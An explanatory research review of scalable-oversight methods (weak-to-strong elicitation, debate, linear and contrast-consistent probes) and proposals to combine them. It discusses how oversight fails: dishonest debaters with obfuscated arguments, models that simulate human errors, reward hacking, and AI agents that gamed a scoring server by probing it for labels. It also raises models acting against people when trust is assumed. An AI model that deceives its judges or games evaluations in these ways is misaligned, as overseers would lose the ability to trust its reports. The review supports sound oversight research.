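# Combining weak-to-strong elicitation with debate and interpretability cross-checks

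## What weak-to-strong elicitation, debate and probes each do

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers train language models largely by having people compare or grade outputs, then making the favoured outputs more likely. When graders cannot see a mistake, this training rewards answers that only look right. One proposed remedy, weak-to-strong elicitation, trains a strong model on imperfect labels from a weaker source and relies on the strong model to generalize past the errors. Elicitation here means getting a model to report what it already represents about a question, rather than teaching it something new. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other before a less capable judge. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal state instead of its stated answer, most simply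 with a small classifier called a probe. Each of these methods has known weaknesses, and researchers have proposed combining them so that one supplies the labels, judge or check that another lacks.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that has written a million lines of very complicated code. Somebody has to decide whether the code is safe to run, but no reviewer can follow the whole program, and tests catch only the faults they happen to trigger. However, the model that wrote the code may have some internal representation of whether the code does harm.

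A team using weak-to-strong elicitation would collect thousands of shorter programs, have reviewers or a small model label them safe or unsafe (with some labels wrong), train the strong model on those labels, and then ask it whether the million-line program is safe. A team using debate would assign one copy of the model to argue that the program is safe and another to argue that it isn't. A reviewer would read the exchange and perhaps the forty lines of code they ended up disputing. A team using probes would feed the program to the model, record the model's internal activations, and apply a classifier trained to separate safe code from unsafe code in cases with known answers.

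### Weak-to-strong elicitation

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a model far more capable than they are, so Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the person. They did three rounds of finetuning, which is further training on a specific task. First, they finetuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. Its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels. Second, they finetuned a much larger model on the weak labels to produce the strong student. Third, they finetuned another copy of the original large model on correct labels. The accuracy of this third model is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for the large model's full ability on the task.

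The three accuracies yield one number, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels gets 1. Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can compute PGR only on tasks where the method is unnecessary, and can't compute it for the million-line program.

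A student is thought to be able to outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task, and the labels only have to indicate which of its many representations people want. How much the student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of errors in the labels. In a synthetic test, Burns and colleagues built a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. The student could find no pattern in those errors and became much more accurate than its labels.

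With real weak models, the results varied by task. On 22 standard language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict people's preferences between two responses, PGR was usually about 10%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how developers train assistants.

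Plain finetuning pushes the student to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary confidence loss. Write f for the student's predicted probability, w for the weak label, and f̂ for the student's own prediction hardened to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The formula is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α)·w + α·f̂. For the largest students α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor's label is 0 and the student's own verdict is 1, the target is then 0.75, and the student's verdict outweighs the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language benchmarks went from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with the added term. The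 hardening step also contains an assumption: the threshold puts exactly half of each batch on the "1" side, which suits balanced benchmarks and would not suit a collection of programs of which nearly all are safe.

Theory has since explained part of the mechanism. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for two-layer networks that a strong model can learn the target direction from a specialized weak model's outputs. The number of training steps depends on the dimension of a small subspace, not of the whole input. They assume that pretraining has already supplied this subspace, which contains the target direction. The theorem therefore covers the case where the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, but does not provide a way to tell whether it does.

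The best recent scores should be read with caution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. But the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a tuning set. Some agents changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score.

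How well the methods transfer to other settings is more informative. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. (The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while the technical post describes one that had scored 0.78.) As of 2026, weak-to-strong training can close most of the gap on small models and benchmarks, but it brought no measurable gain in the one reported production trial.

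Unsupervised elicitation, a related line of work, uses neither weak labels nor correct ones. It tries to identify what a model itself takes to be true, for instance by searching for a set of labels that fit together logically. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators scored only 60% on the test questions, and prompting the model with their labels left much of its ability unused. The paper also includes a case designed to make the method fail, an arbitrary preference for poems containing the word "sun". The method could not recover this preference because nothing in the model's notion of a good poem points to it. Elicitation works only for concepts that a model already represents prominently.

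### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model receive a question and opposing answers, then argue for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks a winner. Training rewards each debater for winning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) states the hope behind the design, which is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone.

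The hope depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors claimed is true in this game. Suppose the million-line program does contain a backdoor. The debater arguing for "safe" has to defend an account of the entire program, while its opponent needs to find only one part that contradicts that account, such as a function that opens a network connection after a certain date. If the first debater replies that the function never runs, the dispute narrows to whether any other part of the program calls it, and the judge may need to look at only a few lines. Irving and his co-authors showed that in an idealized version of the game with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions that would take far too long to verify in full.

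The narrowing can fail. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. For example, a safety proof for the program might have a thousand steps, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater would say the same about a sound proof, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this obfuscated-arguments problem as one where the dishonest debater follows a strategy that takes little computation, while the honest debater would have to solve an intractable problem to answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks the argument into sub-claims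 and the other assigns each a probability, so the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The protocol's guarantees hold only under further assumptions about the argument.

Debate has had mixed results in experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that it did better on every kind of task than consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. But it did clearly better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A judge who lacks a document is a poor model of a judge who lacks ability, which is the difficulty in the case of the million-line program.

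*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge marked the solution right or wrong. Debate improved on consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 (a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers). In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, and removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the rebuttals narrow the dispute.

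People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between two statements about obscure technologies, before and after reading a debate. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so debate mostly corrected mistaken prior beliefs, and these judges were still far from reliable. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be chance.

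These three studies used debate on models that had already been trained, but the theory predicts truthful arguments only after training has rewarded models for winning debates. Carro and colleagues describe their *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first work to find that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting its grader's errors. They compared debate training with ordinary training on another model's ratings.

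### Probes and features

A language model converts each token of its input, a word or a piece of one, into a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer of the network revises the list. These numbers are the model's activations. A supervised linear probe takes the activations φ for many statements with known truth values and learns a direction θ and an offset b, so that

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays unchanged, and a probe costs very little to train.

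This kind of probe needs labels, and the reviewers of the million-line program have no relevant ones. They can instead use easy-to-hard generalization, which means training the probe on questions whose answers people can check and applying it to questions whose answers they can't. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to pick out correct solutions to math word problems.

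Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, does without labels. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question the researcher makes two inputs, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and records the activations for both. The next step subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" inputs from each "Yes" input, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the probe would mostly detect which word came last. The probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions, and training minimizes

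L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over the questions. The first term is for consistency: a statement and its negation should have probabilities that sum to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The second term, for confidence, excludes that solution by pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01. With both at 0.5 it is 0.25, all of it from the second term.

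The formula doesn't refer to truth, which causes two problems. First, the probe finds an axis but not which end of it means "true", so the sign has to come from elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that scores better in evaluation, which a user without correct labels could not do. Second, any other property that the model represents clearly and that reverses between the two versions of a question will also give a low loss. A standard example of such a salient non-truth feature is whether an answer agrees with a person named in the prompt.

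When Canavan and colleagues added features of this kind to mathematics questions, both supervised-on-easy and unsupervised methods performed worse with the most salient ones. They also tested methods on computer commands, using training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were harmless, a mixture that anyone screening real code would expect. No method they tested performed reliably across their challenges.

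Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds a model's activations from only a few of them at a time. Researchers interpret each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a difficulty common to all attempts at elicitation. The strong student could report on the program in two ways. As a direct translator, it would look up what the model represents about the program and report that in plain language. As a human simulator, it would work out what the human evaluator would believe about the program and report that.

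The two give the same answer on every short program that the reviewers label correctly, so training on those labels favors neither. Where the reviewers err, the human simulator fits the labels better because it predicts the errors too. The two differ in a useful way only on programs that the reviewers cannot assess, and nobody has labels for those. Adding more data from programs that the reviewers can check therefore does not help.

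Although CCS uses no human labels, its probe could still find the model's representation of human opinion instead of the truth. A person who believes that a program is safe also disbelieves that it is unsafe, so what an evaluator would say is about as consistent under negation as the truth. Such a probe could therefore satisfy both terms of the loss.

Burns and colleagues tested how readily a student imitates its supervisor, as a human simulator would. Their students agreed with the weak supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so the students had learned some of its errors, though larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. They then made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt ("I think this is correct", or "incorrect"). Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.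 The favourable results therefore depended in part on GPT-4 being poor at predicting the mistakes of a much smaller model. As Burns and colleagues point out, a language model trained on most of what people have written should be much better at predicting human mistakes.

### Ways of joining the methods

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (December 2023) described eight ways to combine weak-to-strong training with methods that help people judge a model's work, such as recursive reward modelling, in which people rate the work with help from other models. Leike was then one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team and a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiments. The table sorts his list by where the second method enters.

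| Combination | What happens | Where the second method enters |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling, then weak-to-strong | People label preferences with AI help; a strong reward model generalizes from the labels | Before training, as better labels |
| Weak-to-strong on a model from scalable oversight | Oversight trains the model first; weak-to-strong training follows | Before training, as a better starting model |
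| Debate with weak-to-strong | People judge some debates; a strong model learns to judge new ones | In the judge |
| Task decomposition with weak-to-strong | A strong reward model grades the smallest subtasks | In the judge |
| Scalable oversight with a weak-to-strong model | The strong student takes part in the oversight procedure | In the judge, or as its assistant |
| Weak-to-strong for validation | Oversight trains the model; a weak-to-strong reward model evaluates it | After the answer, as a check |
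| Recursive reward modelling for validation | Weak-to-strong supplies the training signal; people with AI help look for faults | After the answer, as a check |
| Division of labour | Oversight covers tasks that people can supervise; generalization covers the rest | Neither method acts on the other |

These were proposals, and Leike reported no experiments on them. Several need a strong reward model that stays accurate while another model trains to score well on it, and he noted that his team had not yet studied whether a weak-to-strong reward model would stay accurate. He listed interpretability among the possible validation techniques, arguing that every additional consistency check makes lying harder. Interpretability can also be used earlier, during training. One method found by the agents of Wen and colleagues, with a PGR of 0.93, trains a CCS probe on the strong model and compares its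 predictions with the weak labels. Examples get a high weight in training if the two agree and a very low weight if they disagree. The method also searches over model weights and averages sixteen runs, so it is unclear from the score how much the probe contributed.

Leike's caution applies most directly to the last row of the table. A team that uses weak-to-strong training on questions it cannot evaluate takes, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization". Its only evidence may be results from other settings and a handful of very expensive spot checks. He added that superhuman models would probably recognize when people were taking the leap, which makes it a natural moment for a model to act against them. He preferred to avoid the leap, and suggested using weak-to-strong training for validation, to make scarce human labels go further, or with some other trusted check behind it. If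 a weak-to-strong model has generalized wrongly, using it as the check gives a misleading test result, while using it as the reward trains the same error into the system that people go on to use.

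## Using debate to give the weak supervisor better labels

In the first row of Leike's list, people label data with the help of recursive reward modelling, and a strong student then learns from their labels. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested this approach with debate instead, using a small model in place of the people. The idea relies on the strong model knowing things that its supervisor doesn't. If debate can pass some of that knowledge to the supervisor in a form it can check, the labels should contain fewer errors for the student to copy.

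### How the procedure works

Lang and colleagues used four datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between chatbot replies). They turned each into a two-way classification task, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. They took up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and split each sample in half.

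1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, debate each example for three turns, with the opposing answers assigned at random. One debater makes its case, the other argues the opposite and lists flaws in the first speech, and the first debater replies.
2. On the first half of the data, four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B learn the task. Each sees the question with a debate transcript appended and trains on the correct label. The four copies read four different debates about the same question.
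3. The four models then read questions and debates from the second half, without correct labels. The mean of their predictions becomes the weak label, which is a probability and not a hard yes or no.
4. Another copy of Qwen-14B trains on these weak labels and becomes the strong student.

The debaters followed prompts and had no training in debate. The weak models acted as judges and, unlike most judges in debate experiments, had learned from thousands of correct labels which features of a transcript go with right answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts this training with its own design, in which the weak judge stays frozen. Training a supervisor on text written by the model it will supervise is risky, because the model could argue well on questions with known answers until the supervisor learns to rely on its arguments, then mislead it on the rest. Qwen-14B showed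 no sign of this strategy, and the only dishonesty in the experiment came from assigning one debater the wrong answer.

### What the students gained

On SciQ, a Qwen-7B model trained without debates scored 90.0%. A student trained on that model's labels reached 91.5%, the debate student reached 92.6%, and the strong ceiling was 93.4%. The PGR with debate is therefore

(92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 2.6 / 3.4 = 76.5%

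and without debate it is 1.5 / 3.4 = 44.1%. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent for each way of making the labels. Its last two rows give the PGR with plain labels and with the full debate method.

| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Plain weak supervisor, no student) | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Plain weak supervisor | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
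| Plain weak supervisor, with confidence loss | 91.4 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 49.5 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Debate, one weak model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Debate, four weak models, one shared debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Debate, four weak models, four debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Correct labels (strong ceiling) | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |
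| PGR, plain weak supervisor | 44.1 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| PGR, debate with four weak models and four debates | 76.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 70.0 |

The full method came first on every dataset. The consultancy and market-making rows test whether any text from the strong model would have helped as much. The consultant, one copy of Qwen-14B, defended the wrong answer half the time. In market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, a single debater argues for whichever answer the plain weak model rejected. Neither did clearly better than using no text.

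In market-making, an opponent argues against the plain weak model's answer. That model is right on about nine SciQ questions in ten, so the opponent argues for the wrong answer about nine times in ten. A reader trained on these arguments can learn to distrust them, but from the side argued it can infer only the plain weak model's original answer. In a debate, each answer has a defender, so the reader learns nothing from the choice of sides and has to use the content of the arguments.

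On SciQ, most of the gain came from giving each weak model in an ensemble a different debate. A single weak model trained on debates improved the student by only 0.2 points over plain labels. Averaging four weak models that had read the same debates and differed only in their finetuning seed added another 0.1. When each of the four read a different debate, the student gained a further 0.8.

Averaging helps only when the models make different mistakes. If four predictions have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

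σ² (1 + 3ρ) / 4

With ρ = 0.9, averaging removes less than a tenth of the variance, and with ρ = 0.5 it removes over a third. If one debater makes a false claim and its opponent misses it, the claim may mislead all four models that read the same transcript, whatever their seeds. In a second debate on the same question, the claim may not come up, or the opponent may catch it. Lang and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage to the diversity of the debates.

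### Weaknesses in the evidence

PGR makes these results look bigger than they are. The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is only 2 to 4 points on each dataset, so each extra point of accuracy adds at least 25 points of PGR. On SciQ, the plain student gets 8.5% of questions wrong, the debate student 7.4% and the ceiling model 6.6%. Debate's gain over plain finetuning is therefore 1.1 points on SciQ, and it is 0.6 or 0.7 points on the other datasets. The tables give one figure per cell, without confidence intervals. On a test set of 2,000 items, an accuracy of 92% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so any single comparison could be partly luck. All four differences favor debate, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

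Of the four datasets, AnthropicHH should not count. Accuracies on it range from 48.8% to 50.8%, and guessing between the two options gives 50%. Even the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, learned practically nothing, so the debate student's PGR of 70% is not evidence that it recovered any skill. This is unfortunate, because AnthropicHH is a preference dataset, the closest of the four to the data developers use to train assistants.

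A second problem is that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of averaging. It lacks a comparison with an ensemble of four weak models that read no debates and differ in some other way, such as being trained on different samples of the data. Lang and colleagues also don't specify whether the consultancy and market-making students learned from four-model ensembles. If those students didn't, the fair comparison is with the single-model debate row, which reduces debate's advantage on SciQ to 0.1 or 0.2 points.

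The effect of ensemble size is also odd. Lang and colleagues report a clear improvement from three members to four, then almost no change up to six. If the models are about equally good and equally correlated, each new member should help less than the one before, so a jump at the fourth suggests that noise between runs is about as large as the effect.

The setup also tests a mild version of the problem, because the strong model is only twice the size of the weak one, whereas Burns and colleagues paired GPT-2-level supervisors with GPT-4. Lang and colleagues avoided GPT-2 because it can't work with a strong model's arguments, which suggests that the method needs a supervisor good enough to follow the debate. The confidence loss, which helped Burns and colleagues most when the gap between supervisor and student was large, made little difference here and hurt results on CosmosQA.

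The debater model, Qwen-14B, was not very capable either. It lost track of long transcripts and stopped following instructions, so going beyond three turns lowered accuracy. The student is the same model, so a false belief that both debaters hold can pass through the transcript into the labels and back into the student.

Finally, both halves of the data were drawn at random from the same dataset, so the weak models never had to read debates on harder kinds of questions than those they were trained on. A reviewer of the million-line program would have to do so, because the only debates with known outcomes would be about programs short enough to check.

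### Earlier attempts in 2024

Others had tried combining the two approaches before Lang and colleagues, who present their study as the first to show that the combination improves results. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several aids separately on SciQ. Bagging, which averages models trained on different samples of the data, made the labels more accurate. Boosting, which trains each new model on its predecessors' mistakes, barely improved the labels and brought students no consistent gain. Three rounds of debate slightly lowered the weak model's accuracy, from 67.6% to 66.7%, and the student's, from 82.6% to 82.2%. Replacing the debate with neutral background knowledge from one strong model raised the two accuracies to 74.9% and 84.8%. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate,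 Align*, included debate in the formal definition of their framework, but none of their reported experiments isolates its effect.

Debate probably failed on SciQ because of the model that read the arguments. Sang and colleagues used a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters and didn't train it on debates. When asked whether organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen, the model correctly answered no. It changed its answer to yes after reading two short arguments, one that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and the other that organic compounds contain carbon. Lang and colleagues used a larger model and trained it on transcripts with correct labels, and either change could explain their positive result.

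### Debate as a labeller on harder tasks

In a study published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at the labels. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it exactly matched the target grid.

The same strong model proposed and criticised each solution, and the researchers did not force it in either role to defend a claim it believed was false. In the consultancy baseline, the judge read the proposer's defence and no critic took part. The table shows the difference debate made in macro-F1 points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, with the consultancy figure first and the debate figure second.

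| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, with 95% interval | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
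| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Two things went wrong in the last two pairings. First, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than the judge working alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better. Second, once a critic appeared in the transcript, the judges tended to summarize its statement as testimony instead of checking it against the problem. Because both faults occurred in the same two pairings, the study cannot show whether either alone would cancel the benefit. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

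A more obvious predictor, whether the strong model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict where debate would work. The strong model was better at checking in every pairing, including the two where debate failed. For debate to improve the labels, the strong model has to check solutions better than the judge does, and the judge has to be able to make use of that better checking.

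In the three pairings where debate worked, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones hardly changed. Reducing false approvals is more useful when the labels are used for training, because a false approval rewards a bad solution, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good one.

Where debate worked, the rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second independent consultant to match the extra computation gave no reliable gain in one code pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in another. The judges evidently needed an independent check on the solution rather than more arguments for it.

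In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 also came within 3 points of the critic's own. Debate therefore produced labels about as good as the critic's verdicts, and a team that trusted its critic could almost do without the judge. The judge matters when the critic might mislead, but these experiments did not test that case because every critic was free to argue for its own verdict.

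The size of the gain depends on how weak the judge is without help. Elasky and colleagues first gave the judge elaborate instructions to distrust the proposer. With simpler instructions, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they treat as the robust figure for this original pairing. With a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores under debate hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if the critic supplies something that a better judge can work out alone.

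Their work on a third dataset, BigCodeBench, revealed errors in the "correct" labels. In earlier experiments on it, debate appeared to raise the judge's rate of false approvals from 30%, when the judge saw only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty specifications and tests. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test was written to accept only nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, the judge approved it, and the approval was counted as an error. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Such faults could also affect Lang and colleagues' method, since it uses correct labels to teach the weak models which arguments to believe.

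Since one good critique provides most of the benefit, other researchers have asked whether a weak supervisor could write critiques instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's work. The method filters the comments and trains the strong model to behave as it did when given the better ones. The paper reports improvement on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science, and lists combining the method with debate as future work.

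### From better labels to a better student

Elasky and colleagues measured labels but did not train a student on them, so their study doesn't show whether better labels improve the student. Lang and colleagues trained students, but their tables omit the accuracy of the debate-assisted labels. Their PGR figures use the plain weak model as the baseline, so a high PGR could come from better labels, generalization beyond those labels, or both.

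The student may improve less than the weak labels do. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, background knowledge raised the accuracy of the weak labels by 7.3 points and that of the student by 2.2. They also compared two ways of building ensembles from GPT-2-medium. The one with slightly more accurate labels (71.9% against 71.4%) produced a slightly worse GPT-2-XL student (73.1% against 73.8%). These differences are small enough to be noise, but in theory more accurate labels can produce a worse student.

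Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that are linear in their labels and that minimize squared error. In the simplest case, the student can represent only certain functions, and training keeps the part of the labels that lies among them. Write f for the truth, e for the supervisor's error, P for the part a student can represent and Q for the rest. The student's average squared error is then

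‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can learn. Errors the student can't learn add nothing to its own error, however large they are. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Finetuning a whole language model isn't linear, so the formula doesn't apply directly to Qwen-14B. It does agree with the synthetic test of Burns and colleagues, in which students copied systematic label errors but not random ones.

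Debate may change the kind of errors in the labels as well as their number. Without debate, the weak model's mistakes may come partly from gaps in knowledge that the student doesn't share, and the student can correct some of those mistakes. After a debate, the remaining mistakes are likely to include cases where Qwen-14B made a wrong answer sound convincing. The student is another copy of Qwen-14B, so it may learn those mistakes especially easily. Debate could then make the labels more accurate while leaving the student less able to improve on them. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often the student repeats wrong labels with and without debate.

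That test needs some correct labels, and Li and Cai prove that this is unavoidable in their setting. They construct two cases with identical unlabelled data and identical supervisors' outputs. The student does better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Without correct labels, no procedure is guaranteed to tell the cases apart more often than a coin flip would. A team that used debate to label long programs would still need some programs whose safety it had established by other means.

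## Training the debate judge by weak-to-strong generalization

Debate can help a weak reader produce better labels, but someone still has to read every transcript. Leike's list also includes a method that needs far fewer readers, in which people judge some of the debates and a strong model learns from their verdicts to judge the rest. The people are the weak supervisor, and the model is the strong student learning to decide which debater is right.

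### How the procedure would work

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the idea in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. Two copies of a model debate a set of questions. People read the transcripts and record which debater they think is right.
2. The strongest available model trains on the transcripts and verdicts with a weak-to-strong method, such as the confidence loss. It outputs f, its probability that the first debater is right.
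3. This model judges new debates, many more than people could read. If the debaters are in training, the first receives f as its reward and the second receives 1 − f.

The confidence loss assumes that half of each batch should be labeled 1. In debate, this holds if the two sides speak in random order, because the first debater is then right about half the time, even if nearly all the programs are safe.

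The usual alternative is to prompt a small model to judge, without training it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did this for competition-style mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The stronger model learned to solve problems and to criticise solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on correct answers.

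A side experiment suggests that the small judge held back the stronger model's training. When the researchers trained the stronger model on correct labels to classify solutions itself, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the small judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. Using the strong model as the judge would remove this obstacle, but it would have to be trained on people's verdicts instead of correct labels.

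Training the judge this way would also give up a safeguard. In the original design, people can trust the judge because it is a person or a weaker model, but this judge is as capable as the debaters and no easier to check. People could also ask such a model the question directly. The debate mainly serves the people in the first step, who may judge more accurately from a transcript than from the question alone.

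There is no known direct test of a weak-to-strong debate judge. In the closest experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) finetuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier studies, covering 851 debates and 760 consultancies about short stories. Roughly one verdict in ten may have been wrong. On held-out transcripts, the finetuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original. But this was ordinary finetuning, with no ceiling model trained on correct labels, so PGR can't be calculated. A direct test would also have to measure how the judge rules on debates that the human readers got wrong.

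### The right side, or the side people would pick

Carro and colleagues included a question about US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it amounted to exploratory research. Suppose the first debater defends the correct statement with a dry account of flight restrictions. The second tells a fluent story about prototypes and cancelled budgets, and the human reader sides with the second. The label is then w = 0, where 1 means the first debater is right. Suppose also that the strong model has learned about Concorde and starts with f = 0.8.

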